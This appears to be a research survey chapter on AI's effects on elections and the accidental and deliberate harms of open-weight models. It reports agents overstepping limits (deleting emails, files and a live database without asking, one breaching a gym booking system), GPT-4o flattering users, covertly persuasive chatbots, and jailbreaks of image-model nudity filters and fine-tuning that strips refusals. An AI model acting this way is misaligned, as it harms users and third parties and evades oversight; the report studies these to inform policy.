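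Chatbots can also persuade people to act. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with a chatbot raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign might therefore gain more by mobilising supporters than by converting opponents. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and these experiments don't show that a chatbot can get people to vote.

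Voters' choice of candidate is harder to influence than their opinion on an ordinary issue. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* summarises a companion study in *Nature* in which Lin and colleagues tested this with models that promoted a candidate for national office. The models persuaded only people who had initially opposed that candidate. They were less persuasive when they discussed personality instead of policy, and least persuasive in the United States, where most voters already have firm party loyalties.

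### From the experiment to the electorate

All these participants were paid to talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when people choose their own topics. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After a four-week introduction, one group got a version secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

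The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved them by 0.034, which was barely statistically significant. If the proposal had been on a ballot, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 21 percentage points and 1 point, though the 1-point shift was not statistically significant.

Timing explains part of the gap, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it could fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If 40% of the open conversation's effect remained, it would fall from 0.36 to 0.14, still about four times the effect of secret persuasion.

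Exposure explains more of the gap. The researchers chose basic income because it relates to jobs and money, and they added news stories and suggested topics to prompt discussion of both, but 40% of the secretly targeted users never saw basic income mentioned. Those who did usually saw only a passing mention. The sentences about it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. The secretly targeted users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it, so a company whose chatbot argued harder might lose customers.

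A simple calculation shows how a large effect in an experiment can become a small one in an electorate. **The figures below are an illustration, not an estimate of any real campaign:**

average shift = shift in the experiment × share of people reached × share of the effect that lasts

Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Suppose that all of them had a conversation that moved them 10 points in the same direction, and that 40% of the effect lasted until election day:

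10 × 0.08 × 0.40 = 0.32 points

This estimate is too high, because most people who ask chatbots about politics want facts, such as the date of the election, and wouldn't have a long argument with a model trying to persuade them. If only one in ten of the 8% had such an argument, the average shift would be 0.03 points. These are also points on a scale of agreement, and many people who become slightly less sure of an opinion will still vote the same way.

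Velez and colleagues' results offer a rough check on the method. Multiplying the effect of their open conversation by the 60% of users who encountered the subject, and by 40% to account for fading, gives 0.36 × 0.60 × 0.40 ≈ 0.09. Even this estimate is more than twice the 0.034 they measured, probably because it treats a brief mention as a whole conversation.

Even a lasting shift of 0.3 points could decide a very close race if it turned into votes, although the other side could use the same methods. Velez and colleagues used a restrained instruction and an unmodified model, so a model trained to persuade, or one that people confide in for years, might have more influence. On present evidence, though, a propagandist's main obstacle is getting people to listen, and AI has helped far less with that than with reducing the work of writing.

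### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes may also help people who never make them. Once the public knows that AI can fake a recording, a politician caught on a real recording can say it is fake. Researchers call this benefit the "liar's dividend".

The excuse that a genuine recording was made with AI is hard to disprove, since even Full Fact's professional fact-checkers were often unsure whether AI was involved. Chatbots are not much help to ordinary users either. Ahmed reports that in tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, most could not identify AI-generated images, sound or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Reliable labels on genuine recordings would weaken the excuse, but most recordings have none.

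Before the midterms, Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported experts' worry that voters would start to doubt real material, but this worry doesn't show that the excuse works. The best direct evidence comes from five older survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, which Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) describe in *The Liar's Dividend*. Participants read about real political scandals and a politician's claim that the story was false. The claim won back some support when the scandal was reported in text, but it had little effect when there was video. The experiments predate the wide availability of convincing video generators, so video may no longer offer the same protection against false denials.

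The broader fear is that people will stop believing anything. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, considers a slow loss of trust in institutions a greater danger than AI-driven election upsets. That loss would also be much harder to measure, because trust can fall for many reasons. Simon and Altay argue that exaggerated alarm about AI and elections may itself reduce people's trust in democracy, even where the fakes have persuaded almost nobody.

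## What harm can follow by accident when a flawed open model cannot be recalled?

A company that finds a fault in a closed model can withdraw or repair the model for every user at once. If it has published the weights, it can only offer a better version and hope that people switch. The best-documented case is an image generator that stayed in circulation long after researchers found images of child abuse in its training data. News outlets have also reported accidents with open-source agents (programs that let a model act on a user's behalf), but closed products have caused similar accidents.

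### What the developer gives up

A developer has all the powers in the table only while requests pass through computers that it or a licensed host controls.

| Power | With a closed model | After publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Stop running it | Take down the download page, while existing copies go on working |
| Repair it | Replace the weights once, for everyone | Publish a new version, which each user can install or ignore |
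| Filter its use | Check every request and answer | Supply a filter with the model, which users can switch off |
| See misuse | Examine the records of what people asked | Nothing, because other people's computers send back no records |
| Suspend a user | Close the account | Nothing, because a downloaded copy needs no account |

Some influence over an open model remains after its release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that halting downloads can slow a model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make the old version obsolete sooner. It also suggests that filters supplied with a model can prevent accidental harm, even though anyone can disable them. People who don't want to misuse a model have little reason to remove its filters, so the filters may still protect careless users even if they don't stop determined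 criminals.

People who lack the hardware to run a large open model can use it through a hosting company, which can filter requests and close accounts much as a developer would. But each host sets its own rules, and the developer can't make them all adopt a fix.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model then used in ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version without users having to do anything. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. It could stop offering the file, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

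Casper and colleagues compare what OpenAI could do if someone found a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b. They don't report that it has one. Central control also has a disadvantage, because GPT-4o's faulty update reached users the same way the repair did, without their choosing it. Someone who runs a private copy of an open model doesn't receive bad updates or repairs this way. The inability to recall a model therefore matters most when the fault was already present at release and nobody had noticed it.

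### Safeguards that weaken during ordinary fine-tuning

New faults can also appear after release. Fine-tuning changes the weights that hold a model's learned refusals. If none of the new examples involves refusing a harmful request, the training does not penalise the model for refusing less often.

Training a model on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken its safeguards, according to earlier studies cited in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an experiment in which training on school mathematics problems compromised the safeguards of a small Llama 2 chat model. A company could not prevent this by screening such data for toxic content, because there would be none to remove.

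The largest effect comes from models that accept speech. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning three such models on harmless recordings raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from single digits to as much as 87%. That figure is a worst case because the researchers specially selected the recordings. The models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones internally but had become less likely to refuse the harmful ones.

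Suppose a school fine-tunes an open model as a mathematics tutor and tests only its mathematics. The tutor might give a dangerous answer to a pupil who asks about self-harm, although the original model would have responded safely. The experiments measured how models answer test requests, so they don't show how often such a failure has hurt anyone.

Closed models can weaken in the same way, and some of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite used developers' own fine-tuning services. But a closed model stays on the developer's computers after fine-tuning, so the developer can still filter its answers and test the altered version. With an open model, the organisation that fine-tuned it has to do the filtering and testing itself, and may not know that it needs to.

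### Flaws that pass to other products

An unaltered model can also carry a fault into many products. An illustration tool built on an old version of Stable Diffusion will also tend to draw mostly men unless the company that makes it corrects the bias. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rely on a few open models, a flaw in one model can make all the applications built on it fail in similar ways. If a biased model underrates a job applicant, that person might do badly with every employer whose software uses the model. If the employers used independently made models, some might still assess the applicant fairly.

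After the original developer publishes corrected weights, a company that built a product on the flawed model has to notice them, download them, repeat its own fine-tuning and test the result. If its customers run the product themselves, they must also install the update. Any of them may decide that updating a product that appears to work isn't worth the trouble. Casper and colleagues add that open models are often modified and redistributed several times, sometimes in different countries, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible for a fault.

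However, outsiders are more likely to find a flaw in an open model, so open release can bring the flaw to light sooner, even though copies with the flaw can stay in use for longer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the survey by Bengio and colleagues, mentions that unresolved biases can pass to many downstream systems, but also that far more people can examine the model and help its developer correct the next version.

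### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Both happened with LAION-5B, an open dataset of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. LAION, a German nonprofit, published it for research, and AI companies used it to train image generators. Because the dataset held links rather than the images themselves, anyone who wanted to train on it had to download the images, so copies ended up on computers that LAION didn't control.

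David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, mainly compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with those of images that child-protection organisations had already identified, and also used software to look for possible new ones. He found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*.

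LAION's filters for such material had missed some of it. LAION took the dataset down in December 2023, as soon as it learned of the findings, and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION had removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million, after comparing the dataset with lists of known images and links from child-protection organisations and Thiel.

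LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then. That bound covers only material those organisations already knew about, since a list of known images can't identify an unknown one. People with old copies could use the cleaned version to repair them safely, by deleting everything missing from the new version without looking at any of the images, but they had to choose to do so. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee, yjernite, later flagged what appeared to be a copy of the original dataset on the company's own site and asked whoever had posted it to update or remove it.

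Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. A model stores what it learned from all the pictures across its weights, not as separate files that someone could delete, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have found such knowledge hard to remove. Thiel therefore called for developers to withdraw the "tainted models" too, as ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports.

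The best known was Stable Diffusion 1.5, made by the company Runway. Runway removed it from Hugging Face on August 29, 2024, more than eight months after Thiel's report, and described the removal as the planned retirement of code it no longer maintained. People had downloaded the model from the site over 6 million times in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

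The model stayed in circulation after its removal. Another site, Civitai, still offered it, along with hundreds of models derived from it. An exact copy returned to Hugging Face as Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, which Comfy-Org says it keeps for purposes such as testing old models. The takedown achieved little, since a copy ranked second in Longpre and colleagues' download figures for the year after Runway removed the original.

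The harm from the abuse images in the training data is hard to separate from deliberate misuse. A Partnership on AI (2024) case study about the child-safety organisation Thorn reports that offenders still used models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 more than any other tool to make abuse imagery. It attributes the risk partly to the abuse images in the training data, but also notes that the developers had trained the model on adult sexual images alongside ordinary pictures of children, and that offenders had trained some versions further. Removing 2,236 links before training might therefore have made little difference to what offenders could produce.

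The IEEE Spectrum article argues that there is another harm, because any use of a model trained on these images victimises the children again, whatever the model produces. If so, every remaining copy prolongs the harm, even when its owner uses it only to draw landscapes.

Openness also helped expose the problem, since Thiel could search the dataset only because LAION had published it. ABC News names Midjourney, a closed image generator, among the products that drew on LAION's data. Outsiders can't inspect Midjourney's training data to see whether it included the same images. But if it did, the company could have stopped running the affected model the day it found out.

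### Accidents with open-source agents

In an agent, a language model decides on actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and a surrounding program carries them out. A well-known open-source example is OpenClaw, which *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes as a platform that connects language models to a web browser, messaging services and add-on "skills". Users run it themselves and choose its model, which can be closed, so an accident with OpenClaw doesn't always involve an open model.

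Agents have caused damage their users didn't intend. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a case in which OpenClaw was supposed to "organize" a user's email. It classed many old messages as expired and deleted them without asking. In another case, it deleted normal system logs in the same way.

The damage can also affect people other than the user. In August 2026, an OpenClaw agent reportedly broke into a gym's booking system and removed another person from a waiting list (Bonk, 2026, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*). The agent was trying to move its own user up the list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*.

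Agents from companies with closed models have had similar accidents. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. The cause of an accident like this may be the model, the program around it or the way the user set it up, and each has a different remedy.

- **The model:** It may misunderstand an instruction or apply a rule inconsistently. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent that refused to "share" emails containing sensitive data but complied when someone asked it to "forward" them. Only a better model, or a check outside the model, would prevent this.
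- **The software:** OpenClaw's own code had a flaw that let a logged-in user run commands they should not have been able to run. Its maintainers can correct such a flaw whichever model people use.
- **The settings:** One OpenClaw user on Reddit described an installation that was open to the internet, stored passwords as plain text and had its protective isolation switched off. Only the person running the installation can fix that, although safer default settings would help.

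The software flaw and the Reddit post come from *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026), a study of complaints about OpenClaw's security. The researchers found 162 relevant posts among more than 25,000 on Reddit and 180 concrete problems in the project's public GitHub issues. The most common types included poor access control, exposure of sensitive data and unsafe command execution. The researchers did not confirm that each reported weakness was exploitable.

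Many accidents involve more than one of the three causes. In the email case, the model misread "organize", the software let it delete messages without confirmation, and the user had given it access to the mailbox. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* puts most of the blame on the model and concludes that simple patches can't solve the problem.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested such explanations by rebuilding reported incidents offline. For each one, they made a second version that lacked only the hazard blamed in the report, and ran agents on both. The effect of the hazard is a simple difference:

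effect = (share of runs with harm when the hazard is present) − (share with harm when it is absent)

In one of the incidents, from July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. The report blamed a setup in which the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. In the rebuilt version, current models deleted the data in about half of the runs. When the researchers gave the tests a temporary database instead, no data disappeared in any of 15 runs. The shared database was therefore necessary for the accident but did not make it inevitable.

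The other incidents followed a similar pattern. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and the other companies mostly don't, so both open and closed models can fail this way. Of 72 incidents that had caused harm outside a test, 62 involved no attacker.

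Changes outside the model prevented much of the damage. In tests where the user had to confirm an action, the models caused no harm. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence also reduced the harm caused by each of the five models. These results weaken the claim that the problem is too deep in the model for simple patches to fix. But real users may approve a request without reading it, and a programmer can write a specific warning only for a hazard someone has already recognised.

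Open release matters here mainly after someone has found a fix. A company that runs its agent as a service can add a confirmation step for all its users. OpenClaw's maintainers can publish the same change, but people who run old versions won't get it until they update. By the time Akhond and colleagues collected their data, 137 of the 180 GitHub issues were closed. That figure measures the maintainers' progress, and the share of users who have installed the fixes could be much lower.

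### Why nobody can count these accidents

The record of incidents is poor even for events that made the news. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reported agent incidents, first published between January 2025 and October 2026, against the most detailed source they could find. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually for a wrong number, date or model name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, an AI agent was blamed in a headline for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

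More seriously, the list contains only accidents that someone noticed and made public. An AI company that runs its model on its own computers can search its records for similar failures. When an open model fails on a private computer, often only the computer's owner knows, and the owner may not recognise the model as the cause or may be too embarrassed to report it. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that accidents with open models are rare. Wang and colleagues' collection can't show whether they are rare either, because it also depends on public reports.

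The number of users is just as uncertain. A single download may be for a brief test or for a product with a million customers, and automated systems may fetch the same file many times. Hugging Face does not track downloads for some copies, including Comfy-Org's copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b show that the model had spread widely, but not how many people were using it or for what.

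Nobody can say whether open models cause more accidents per use than closed ones, because there are no counts of open models' accidents or uses.

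## What harm is done with open models on purpose?

People have used open models to make sexual images of children and of women who never consented, and a Russian propaganda network has run open models on its own computers. There is much less evidence that open models have been used for fraud, terrorism or cyberattacks. The known cases of these often involve a closed service or a program that investigators haven't named.

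Open models suit deliberate offenders because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards cheaply. If offenders also run the model on their own computers, no company can see their requests or close their accounts. But closed services have also produced huge quantities of harmful material, so AI abuse is not necessarily a result of open release.

### Child sexual abuse images

The strongest evidence concerns images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has legal permission to view such material and works to get it removed from the internet. According to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025.

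The total grew much more slowly than the number of videos. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 items for 2024 and 2025 combined, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them still images. The total rose only about 15% in 2025, while still images fell about a third, to roughly 4,600. Reports containing such material rose 154%, from 193 to 491, but one report can cover many images.

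IWF's analysts believe offenders shifted from still images to video, and that the open-source video models released in 2025 may have contributed. This is their impression from watching offenders, because IWF does not record the shift.

The number of still images has since risen again. IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. (IWF's annual totals imply 4,586 for 2025, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.) InternetUA reports that the new figures exclude videos, which IWF says have also become more common.

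All these numbers depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports to them. Offenders keep material on their own devices and exchange it over encrypted networks, where the IWF can't see it. The true amount must be higher than the count and may be growing faster or slower than it.

IWF says that open-source systems "remain the tool of choice" for offenders who generate abuse images, because these systems run privately and accept any request. Its analysts have seen offenders warn one another against online services such as Grok, which might keep records that identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use such services for this purpose.

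Offenders also adapt open models and share the results. On one dark web forum in December 2025, IWF found 202 fine-tuned models, including some trained to reproduce the likeness of identified victims. Offenders have circulated models trained on images of the abuse of one survivor, now in her twenties, whom IWF calls Olivia. AI-generated pictures can harm a real person even when the scene they show never happened.

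Casper and colleagues also describe modified open image models as the most common tools for making synthetic abuse images. Their sources include an earlier IWF report, so this is only partly independent confirmation. Neither source includes a count of images by model, and offenders can remove the hidden information that would help investigators trace an image's origin.

IWF's evidence is also strongest about committed offenders on dark web forums, who care a great deal about anonymity. Other people find abuse images by easier routes. In 2025, IWF found companion chatbot sites that offered sexual conversations with simulated children and could also generate criminal images. Some people reached these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. Users of these sites don't choose the underlying model and may not know whether it is open.

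Children shown in fake sexual images usually can't tell which model someone used to make them. In the first half of 2026, British children sent 420 reports about sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The children were not always certain that the images were fake, and an image can be altered without AI.

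### Sexual deepfakes and the Hugging Face study

Sexual deepfakes of adults mostly target women. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) audited 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and linked 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography. That is about one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men.

Shultz also describes pages that put ordinary photographs and biographical details of members beside links to "nudify" apps, which make a clothed person look naked, so a link did not necessarily mean that a fake nude picture of the member existed. He says that people often make deepfakes with downloaded tools, but his figures measure who appears in this material and do not show how often its makers used an open model.

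Many people use nudify apps instead. YouTube and X sent more than 5.7 million users to them between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026), which summarises a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. The figure doesn't separate apps built on open models from those built on closed ones.

*Unmoderated by Design* (July 2026), a study by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, connects open models to this abuse more directly. It examined Spaces, pages on Hugging Face where visitors can use a model without downloading it. Researchers took the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that the site ranked most relevant on June 25, gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman, and openly asked it to undress her. Seven of the nine complied.

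Nine models are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole site, but visitors are especially likely to find the top-ranked tools. In a separate review of nearly 500 Hugging Face Spaces, only about 15 (3%) showed any sign of checking the pictures they produced. None checked users' requests or the pictures they uploaded, according to a letter to Hugging Face from the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

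To learn what visitors ask for, the researchers also put up their own image-editing tool, which recorded requests without producing any pictures. They did not advertise it for sexual use. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports that the tool received 1,081 requests within a week. The published percentages have different denominators, so the table converts them into approximate counts.

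| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Any request | 100% | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising a person | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Undressing or otherwise sexualising a woman | 95% of the previous row | 622 |
| Sexual and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

About six in ten of all the requests therefore sought to undress or sexualise someone. This figure counts requests rather than people, and a user who got no picture may have tried several times. Such requests can dominate the use of a general image editor that nobody has promoted as a sexual tool, though one week of data from one tool isn't enough to tell how people use Hugging Face in general.

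A Space runs on a website, so its operator could filter requests much as a closed service does, even though the model's weights are public. Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards of some tools but said it could not technically filter requests or scan pictures across the whole platform. AI Forensics responded in August with a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to make such images. Removing those Spaces would take away an easy way to make the images, but it would not affect anyone who had already downloaded the models.

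Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on Hugging Face designed specifically to make pornographic images of female celebrities. The models had explicit file names and violated the site's ban on sexual content made without consent.

### The same abuse on closed services

The largest known outbreak of sexualised deepfakes came from a closed service. In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gained a feature that let users edit a picture with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates from a sample that Grok then produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

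The 23,000 images are nearly three times the 8,029 items that IWF counted in all of 2025, but this doesn't show that Grok produced more criminal images than open models did. IWF's analysts judged each item against criminal law, whereas "sexualised" can cover images that are degrading but legal. CCDH also estimated the total that one service produced, while IWF counted only the items its analysts found.

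The scale of Grok's output is still important because it shows that central control can prevent abuse only if the company uses it. xAI could filter every request or switch the feature off for everyone, which the developer of an open model can't do. Qiwei (2026) cites a separate AI Forensics report from January which found that undressing people without their consent was the most common use of Grok. In June, Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women despite xAI's promises to improve, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

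Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, says that other closed services, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, refuse the kind of plain request that seven of the nine Hugging Face models accepted. This difference between those services and an unmoderated open model matters for someone who acts on impulse and gives up after a refusal.

A more determined user can get further. In October 2026, researchers found a way to make recent image models from OpenAI and Google produce nude pictures fairly consistently, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026). Kern (2026) reports in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* that newer models were even more vulnerable than older ones. This was a test, and it doesn't show how many people have misused the models in this way. Both companies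 can fix the weakness for all users once they know of it.

Closed image generators also make political fakes. The Brennan Center tested six image generators in the spring of 2026 and again before the US midterm elections. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, report that only one company had made real improvements in safety. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) found that OpenAI's new image generator produced images that spread falsehoods about midterm candidates 80% of the time. A propagandist may therefore not need an open model to make a fake picture of a politician.

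### Propaganda on the operators' own computers

Propagandists can use open models to avoid being cut off by an AI company. The operators of DC Weekly, the fake American news site, rewrote articles with an OpenAI model in 2023, and OpenAI could have closed their account. In 2025, the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, the Russia-linked network that added more than 200 websites that year, was running its own modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

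This is a real case of an influence operation using open models, which gave the operators several advantages. Meta had no account to suspend and no record of their requests to examine. The operators could remove the model's refusals to write propaganda. They could also keep using the same version as long as they liked, whereas a closed service may change or retire a model without asking its customers.

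Self-hosting protected CopyCop from the kind of detection that exposed the Iranian operation using ChatGPT, but its websites were public, and its operators sometimes left their instructions to the model in published articles. Researchers can still find and describe such a network from outside, though they have less information than a company with the full record of requests. They may not be able to tell, for example, which drafts the operators rejected or which campaigns they planned but never launched.

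The operators probably lost little quality by using their own models, because much of CopyCop's work was rewriting articles from real outlets, which even a fairly small language model can do. An open model helped less with finding readers, the main obstacle for most propaganda networks.

We can't tell from one network how common this practice is. The case does show that closing propagandists' accounts is a weaker defence than it once was, because a network with modest technical skill can switch to its own model. DC Weekly and the Iranian operation both used closed models, though, so written propaganda doesn't require open ones.

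### Fraud, terrorism and cyberattacks

In 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which criminals used deepfakes to impersonate his colleagues. Public accounts don't establish whether the criminals used an open model. The same is true of many fraud cases, because victims can't tell what software produced the fake they saw or heard.

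Fraudsters could use an open voice or video model with the same privacy as other offenders. This is a reasonable warning, but it is not evidence of how many criminals have done so.

Some real terrorism cases have involved AI, but the role of open models in them is mostly unknown. In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in what the FBI called an act of terrorism. American officials later said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives, but they did not name it. It might have been a closed chatbot, an open model or a service built on one.

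In tests, both open and closed models have given useful answers to some requests that a terrorist might make, even with their safeguards in place, and models with the safeguards removed have refused almost nothing. These tests don't show whether an attacker would choose to use a model, understand its answers and gain anything that a web search wouldn't provide. Warnings about open models and terrorism usually assume that some attackers would.

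The evidence on cyberattacks is better and includes a real case. In July 2025, CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, described malware that relied on an open model made by Alibaba and was aimed at government bodies. The attackers used the model through Hugging Face instead of running it on their own machines, presumably because a hosted copy was more convenient. This gave up much of the secrecy that an open model could have provided.

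Closed models have also been used in serious attacks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic could investigate and close the accounts, but only after the campaign had begun.

Skilled attackers may prefer closed models because those are more capable. The UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K3, an open model that Moonshot released in July 2026, on a simulated 32-step attack. Kimi reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the harmful parts of the attack, so it scored lower because it was less capable. The test covered only one open model, and stronger ones have come out since.

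### What the number of unguarded models means

Models with weakened or missing safeguards are easy to find. Casper and colleagues say that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards and adapted others for malicious tasks. In November 2026, the news site Transformer reported that Hugging Face appeared to be hosting many models that could be used for cyberattacks.

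The number of models with their safeguards removed is a poor measure of harm, because many may be slightly different copies of the same original, and one popular model could do more damage than a thousand that nobody downloads. Removing safeguards also doesn't make a model more capable. A small model that writes poor code will still write poor code, even if it no longer refuses requests.

People also have legitimate reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse. A novelist may want to write about violence, and a security specialist may need to examine malicious software that a cautious model won't discuss. The thousands of modified models are therefore evidence that unguarded models are easy to get, which matters when judging how well safeguards hold, but not evidence of how many people intend harm.

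### When offenders choose an open model

Offenders seem to need open models most when closed services reliably refuse them and getting caught would be disastrous. Both conditions apply to people who make child abuse images, because a large company has strong legal and commercial reasons to block their requests, and a record of those requests could send them to prison. This fits what IWF has observed, that forums ban the use of online services. Making these images is the only harm for which there is good evidence that open models are the main tool.

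Sexual deepfakes of adults are different because many of the people who make them take few precautions. Users of Grok made sexualised images through a service that could keep records of their requests. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* reports that the researchers linked most of the attacks to Grok. Grok's users preferred a convenient service with weak safeguards to the privacy of a downloaded model. Open models are an important source of this abuse, especially through hosted tools and apps, but not the only one.

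Propagandists and hackers have used both open and closed models. A propagandist who loses an account with a closed service can switch to an open model if the work is simple enough. A hacker attempting something difficult may choose a closed model because it is more capable, despite the risk of detection. If open models catch up in ability, that hacker will have less reason to take the risk. In cases of fraud and terrorism, investigators identify the model too rarely to establish which kind is used more.

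The known cases probably understate the role of open models in all of these harms because, as with accidents, nobody has central records of what people do with private copies. CCDH could estimate Grok's output because one service produced it. When someone misuses a private copy, the first sign may be a picture that a victim or an IWF analyst finds online.

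## How much risk does open release add, and do its benefits outweigh it?

Open release adds a lot to some harms and very little to others. It has made sexual deepfakes of private people much easier to produce, but it has done less for propagandists, whose main difficulty is finding an audience. It also has benefits that closed models can't fully match, such as letting outsiders experiment on the model itself. People don't agree on how to weigh these benefits against the harms, so even those who accept the same facts disagree about which models developers should publish.

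### Risk compared with what?

Someone who makes a fake picture with an open model might have managed just as well with Photoshop or a closed image generator. The useful quantity is therefore the marginal risk, which is the harm that open release makes possible beyond what people could do anyway:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to assess it. Their framework has six steps:

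1. **Threat:** Say who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. **Existing risk:** Find out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. **Existing defences:** Describe what limits the harm now, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Evidence of added risk:** Show what open models let people do that they couldn't do before, or which defences would fail.
5. **Ease of defence:** Consider whether new defences could make up the difference.
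6. **Uncertainty and assumptions:** State what has to be true for the conclusion to hold.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found only one complete analysis, a 2023 study of computer-generated child abuse images. That study established a baseline, finding that less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, and traced most of this computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion. The other six studies may have been right about the danger, but they did not show that open models increased it.

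Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. But the steps don't favour either side, and they give very different results for different harms.

### Propaganda text

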